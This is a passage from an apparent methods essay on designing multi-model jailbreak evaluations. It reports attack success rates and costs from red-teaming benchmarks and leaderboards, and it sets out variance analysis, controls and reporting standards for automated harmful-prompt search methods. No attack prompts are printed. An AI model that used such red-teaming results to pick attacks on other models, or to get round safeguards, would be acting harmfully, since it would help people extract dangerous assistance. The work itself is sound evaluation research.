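MLCommons reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on ordinary prompts. The *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results do not name the systems, so outsiders can't use them to compare developers or test the link with capability. The benchmark is still a draft, and its fixed attacks do not adapt to the target as human attackers do. A developer could train a model to resist these attacks without making it much safer against new ones.

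*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models by the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend to reliably get dangerous help from each under identical conditions. The researchers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but found no general method of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost less than an estimated $14,000.

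GPT-5.6 Sol was thus among the strongest models on this test, although it was ten times as likely as Claude Opus 5 to fail on the prompt injection benchmark. The tests cover different harms, and the leaderboard also measures the safeguards around a model. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off their external filters for the 2026 competition, so the competition's attack success rates apply to the models alone and may overstate how often the same attacks would work on the finished products.

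## What a multi-model evaluation would have to show

Researchers should decide what they want to claim before they design a study, because the claim determines which factors must vary. A study does not have to vary the prompt generator, the target model, the search method and the run all at once.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| This model can give this kind of harmful answer | One example that a person has verified, with the model version and settings |
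| This search reaches a certain score on this target | Repeated runs with the same generator and target |
| Method A finds more than method B | Runs of both methods on the same pairings, across several generators and several targets |
| These prompts also work on other models | Replays on several targets, with the baselines described below |
| The result holds for other models | Fresh searches, with several generators, on several models in each of several families |

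Evidence for one claim does not support the claims listed below it. How many models count as "several" depends on how much scores vary between generators, targets and runs.

### Sources of variation in a score

Let y be the score from run r of a search with generator g on target t. We can write it as

y = μ + a_g + b_t + c_gt + d_gtr + e_gtr.

- μ is the average score over all the pairings that the claim covers.
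- a_g is the generator effect, or how much higher or lower scores are when g writes the prompts, whatever the target.
- b_t is the target effect, or how vulnerable t is to generators in general.
- c_gt is the interaction, or how much better or worse g does against t than the first two effects predict. It would include any special effect of a model attacking itself.
- d_gtr is the run effect, or the luck of one particular search.
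- e_gtr is the residual, which covers whatever remains, such as the target's random choice of words when it gives the final answer.

Assume that these effects are independent, and that a study runs each pairing of n_g generators and n_t targets n_r times. All the scores from one generator share the same a_g, so the overall average contains only n_g different generator effects. They contribute σ²_a / n_g to its variance, however many runs there are. The same reasoning for the other effects gives a total variance of

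σ²_a / n_g + σ²_b / n_t + σ²_c / (n_g n_t) + (σ²_d + σ²_e) / (n_g n_t n_r).

Additional runs of the same pairings reduce only the last term.

The ToxSearch studies can't supply these variances because they used a single pairing, so the following standard deviations are invented: 0.10 for targets, 0.05 for generators, 0.04 for the interaction, and 0.08 for runs, including the residual. With one pairing and five runs, the standard error of the average is

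√(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.04² + 0.08² / 5) = 0.124.

| Design | Runs in total | Standard error from the spread between runs alone | Standard error for a claim about other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pairing | 5 | 0.036 | 0.124 |
| One pairing | 50 | 0.011 | 0.119 |
| Five generators, one target | 50 | 0.011 | 0.105 |
| One generator, five targets | 50 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| Five generators, five targets | 50 | 0.011 | 0.052 |
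| Five generators, ten targets | 50 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

On a single pairing, 45 more runs lower the standard error by 0.005. Spreading the same 50 runs over a five-by-five grid cuts it by more than half. The third column shows the standard error researchers would report if they looked only at the differences between runs. For 50 runs on one pairing, that figure is less than a tenth of the correct one.

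In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found this problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had three language models judge the same answers under five wordings of the instructions, and treated the average across all judges and wordings as the true value. A 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, it contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the additional data had narrowed the interval around a wrong estimate.

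Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for agents that work at the command line. The published intervals reflect only repeated runs on the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added variation between tasks and between the programs that operate the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Clark's fallacy and generalisability theory

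Psychologists have had the same problem with words. Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973, using a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964. As *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells it, one experimenter tests randomly chosen nouns and verbs on a group of people and finds that the nouns score significantly higher. A second experimenter tests other nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Both treat a small sample of words as if it were all nouns and verbs, so their tests account for differences between people but not between words. A search study that tests only one pairing of prompt generator and target model can make the same mistake by treating those models as if they represented all models.

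Statisticians call a factor fixed if a study includes every case the claim is about, and random if the tested cases represent a larger group. A study of one generator and one target treats both as fixed, so its results support conclusions only about that pair.

Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a way to estimate how much each random factor, such as raters, test items or occasions, contributes to measurement error (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). Researchers first estimate the variances from a pilot or an existing dataset, then calculate how precise other designs would be. This second step is called a decision study. The table of designs above is a decision study with invented inputs.

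Researchers have recently applied the theory to language models in several roles. The 2025 paper on autoscoring used it for models that grade a Chinese language exam. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) treats the rating model as one of several sources of error. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), on auditing the brands that models recommend, uses a decision study to determine whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

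The theory's main summary figure is the generalisability coefficient, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between the things being compared. For a study that ranks targets, it is

σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_c / n_g + (σ²_d + σ²_e) / (n_g n_r)).

The generator effect cancels out because every target faces the same generators. With the invented numbers, 50 runs per target with one generator give a coefficient of 0.85, while five runs per target, one with each of five generators, give 0.86. An evaluator who wants to rank targets would therefore do slightly better with five generators and a tenth of the runs.

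*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a related ratio, which for prompt searches would be σ²_c / (σ²_b + σ²_c). If this ratio is close to one, the scores mostly reflect the pairings and are weak evidence about the targets themselves. The ratio is 0.14 in the invented example.

These summary figures need confidence intervals too. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of surrounding software. The generalisability coefficient of the combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The combined score might rank models well or not at all, and Gringras advises against basing deployment decisions on it.

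### Estimates from a real grid

The earlier faithfulness test, a grid of eight generators and two sizes of Llama 3.1, is small enough to analyse this way. Its success rates give a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points between generators and 0.9 points for the interaction and noise together. One figure per combination is not enough to separate the interaction from the noise, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes for a similar design. But with 1,500 tests per combination, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which leaves about 0.7 for the interaction.

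The estimated variance between targets is slightly negative. A true variance can't be negative, but the estimate can fall below zero when the two targets' averages are closer together than we would expect from the noise. Analysts usually set such an estimate to zero.

Generators vary more than targets here, unlike in the invented example, but two targets from one family can't show how much targets vary in general. If target effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from two targets runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With five targets it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with 20 it runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times.

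A five-by-five grid gives only a rough standard error, so a researcher could multiply it by about 2.8, instead of the usual 2, to get a 95% confidence interval. In the invented example, the interval would then extend about 0.14 on either side of the average.

### Models from the same family

Five targets from one family are worth less than five from different families. Suppose that the target effect has two parts, one that a whole family shares and one specific to each model. With n_f families and n_m models from each, the target term in the variance becomes

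σ²_family / n_f + σ²_model / (n_f n_m).

If the hypothetical standard deviation of 0.10 combines 0.08 between model families and 0.06 within them, a five-by-five grid has a standard error of 0.088 when all its targets come from one family. The standard error is 0.052, as before, when each target comes from a different family. Taking all the generators from one family increases the standard error in the same way.

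Taking each target from a different family gives the most precise average for a fixed number of targets. The table of claims lists several models per family because the target effect has two parts, differences between families and differences between models within a family, and they can't be separated with only one model from each. If families turn out to differ more than the models within them, researchers can run the next round of searches on new families.

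### Comparing two methods

If methods A and B run on the same pairings of generator and target, a researcher can subtract B's score from A's for each pairing. This cancels the effects that the generator and target have on both methods alike. The differences then reflect A's average advantage, how much that advantage changes from one generator or target to another, and random variation between runs. The shared effects would not cancel if the researcher averaged A's scores over one set of models and B's over another.

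A method's average lead across several target models can be very uncertain. Across twelve targets, RainbowPlus led AutoDAN-Turbo by an average of 3.9 percentage points, but nearly all of that lead came from Llama 2, and RainbowPlus did worse on GPT-4.1 Nano. Even if its lead was the same on each of the other ten targets, the standard error of the average would be 3.8 points. So the data give little reason to expect RainbowPlus to do better than AutoDAN-Turbo on a thirteenth target.

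With only a handful of models, researchers can get more precise results by comparing the models goal by goal. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this kind of item-by-item comparison because the conclusion then rests on the sample of items, not on the few models tested. For prompt searches, the comparison would show whether A beats B on other harmful goals of the same kind, but only for the model pairings tested.

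### Controls

A multi-model study needs five controls. The first is to retest the prompts on the source model, to allow for regression to the mean. Running each of the 437 prompts in the ToxSearch replay five more times would produce about 2,200 answers, roughly as many as two search runs.

Each target should also receive the starting questions, with as many attempts as the evolved prompts get. Panfilov and colleagues used a similar baseline, sending the harmful requests directly to every target. They also gave every target Llama 2's system prompt, and direct requests rarely succeeded with it. Sharing a system prompt makes the targets easier to compare, but it tests them under another model's instructions instead of the ones they normally use.

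People need to check the judge separately on each target because its errors can differ between targets. A reasonable minimum would be 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers per target. If the judge correctly identifies 80% of harmful answers, a sample of 100 would measure that rate to within about 8 percentage points, so smaller differences between targets would remain uncertain.

Equal budgets are hard to define because the target's answers are only part of what a method uses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that auxiliary models, judges, gradient calculations and longer answers also use resources. If we count only the target's answers, a method that asks a large generator for ten drafts and sends only the best one to the target seems to use few resources. Researchers should therefore give each method the same number of answers from the target and report the other resources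 it uses.

### Predicting a family left out

The last control is to predict the results for a model family before testing it. The researchers fit their statistical model to the other families, write down an expected score and a range, and then run fresh searches on the family they left out. They repeat this for each family. As a baseline, they should also predict that every new target will score the average of the old ones. An explanation based on capability or similarity is useful only if it predicts the scores more accurately than this baseline.

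Simply removing models from the analysis is a weaker check. In an analysis of a safety benchmark, Messing dropped each judge in turn and found that judges still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance, compared with 73% for the full panel. This shows that no single judge was responsible for the finding, but it does not test a prediction about a judge from outside the panel.

To support a claim about new models, researchers also have to test their predictions on models they left out of the fitting. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as agents and placed identical adversarial text in one of two parts of the agent's input. Changing the location reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. Using three sets of tasks, they then predicted which location would be riskier for each model on a fourth set, and were right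 76.9% of the time. This tested their predictions on new tasks but not on new models, because the same 13 models were used for both fitting and testing.

The predicted range for a single new model has to be much wider than the confidence interval for the average. With the invented numbers and a five-by-five grid, the standard error is 0.052 for the average, but about 0.115 for the prediction for one new target attacked twice by each of the same five generators. Adding more models could not bring this prediction error below 0.10, the standard deviation between targets, unless the researchers find something that explains why targets differ.

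A researcher who counts each family once needs at least six families to reach the usual 0.05 threshold with a two-sided sign test, even if A beats B in every family. Five families give p = 2 / 2⁵ = 0.06, and six give 0.03.

### Models as a random sample

One objection is that models are not a random sample from any population. A few companies decide which models to release, and researchers pick the ones they can afford to run. Messing treats models as fixed partly for this reason, arguing that researchers usually choose judge models deliberately and do not want to generalise to a population of models.

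This is a good reason to limit a claim, but not to ignore the variation between models. A researcher who treats the tested models as fixed can report a small standard error, but the conclusion then applies only to those models. If the researcher also claims that the result holds for other models, the tested models are being treated as a sample, and the small standard error leaves out most of the uncertainty.

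Many practical questions do concern a fixed list, such as the twelve models that a company offers its customers. If the researchers test n_t models chosen at random from a list of N, survey statistics gives the target term as

(1 − n_t / N) × σ²_b / n_t.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) uses the same correction for benchmark questions. If five of the twelve models in the invented grid are tested, the correction lowers the standard error from 0.052 to about 0.043. If the list contains only the five tested models, the target term is zero and the standard error is 0.026.

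To make a broader claim, researchers can describe the population of models it covers, such as open chat models with 7 to 10 billion parameters released in the past year. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) does this for prompts, treating its three types as examples of a wider set of commonly used strategies. Researchers can use model repositories to list the population and sample from it at random, which would be better than choosing familiar models.

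Testing more models does not correct a biased selection of models. If a study includes only small open models with light safety training, adding 20 more of the same kind makes the average more precise but no more applicable to closed models. Future models may also differ from all current ones. The standard error calculated from the tested models is therefore best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty about other models.

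### Smaller and staged grids

The other common objection is the computing time required. At the speed of the June 2026 ToxSearch study, 50 runs on a five-by-five grid would take just over eight days, assuming that other models run about as fast as Llama 3.1 8B. With larger models or additional methods, a full grid would soon take too long.

But researchers don't have to test every pairing in the grid. In the following design, seven generators each attack three of seven targets, which covers 21 of the 49 pairings.

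| Generator | Targets it attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 7 |
| 5 | 5, 6, 1 |
| 6 | 6, 7, 2 |
| 7 | 7, 1, 3 |

Any two targets share exactly one generator, and any two generators share one target. With the invented numbers, running each pairing once gives the overall average a standard error of 0.047. This is lower than the 0.052 from 50 runs on the full five-by-five grid because the smaller design includes more models.

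Testing only some of the pairings makes comparisons between individual targets less precise. With two runs for each of 21 pairings, or 42 runs in total, the difference between two targets has a standard error of about 0.064. A full seven-by-seven grid with one run per pairing, or 49 runs, would reduce it to 0.048. An incomplete grid is therefore better suited to claims about methods or averages than to ranking targets.

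If each of seven models attacked only itself, the study would need just seven searches, but researchers could not separate the generator's effect from the target's. They could run ToxSearch and ToxSearch-S once on each of the 21 pairings above in about a week. The results would be the first evidence on whether either method keeps its advantage when both the generator and the target change.

Researchers can also run a small pilot grid first to find out which variances are large. In Messing's safety example, using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of combinations, with eight repetitions, reduced it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

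A formula from survey sampling helps to divide the budget after the pilot. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) uses it to decide how many programs to write for each research idea and how many times to run them. If adding a target costs C times as much as one run, the best number of runs per target is about

√(C × run variance / variance between targets).

With one generator and the invented numbers, the ratio of the variances is 0.0064 / 0.0116, counting the interaction in the variance between targets. If adding a target uses as much of the budget as one run, the formula gives 0.7 runs per target, so each target should get a single run. Five runs per target would be best only if adding a target used as much of the budget as about 45 runs.

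A staged study can also stop early. If B clearly beats A in the second family, the claim that A is better everywhere is false, and researchers can use the remaining searches to find out where A is better. But they should set the rules for continuing beforehand. If they add families until the average looks good, or drop generators that did badly in the pilot, the final figures will be too favourable.

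### What to report

Other researchers can add models to a grid only if they can reproduce its conditions and combine its data with their own. Averages are not enough for this. A useful report would include:

- the exact version of each generator, target and judge, with its system prompt, sampling settings, compression and the dates of use;
- the starting questions and rewriting instructions, shared on request if they are too harmful to publish;
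- a table with one row per run, giving the method, generator, target, random seed, score, number of refusals and number of invalid outputs;
- every pairing that failed or that the researchers skipped, with the reason;
- the number of answers from the target and of calls to the generator and the judge;
- the scores from the retest and the starting questions, and the human labels for each target;
- the estimated variances with their confidence intervals, and any predictions with the date on which the researchers made them.

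The table of runs needs only scores and an identifier for each prompt, so researchers can publish it without publishing the prompts. They should also store the targets' answers so others can rescore them with a new judge.

If a search method has several settings, the report should cover every setting the researchers tried. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the gap between the best success rate and the average over all tested settings, along with the share of prompts that led to an unsafe answer under at least one setting. Readers can then see whether the best success rate is typical or came from a lucky choice of settings.

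Anyone who adds a model later should first repeat a few of the original pairings. If the new scores match the old ones, the searches on the added model can be included in the grid. If they differ by more than the variance between runs, something in the setup has changed, such as the judge or the version of a target model. The gap between the two ToxSearch baselines remains unexplained partly because the published papers do not list the individual runs.
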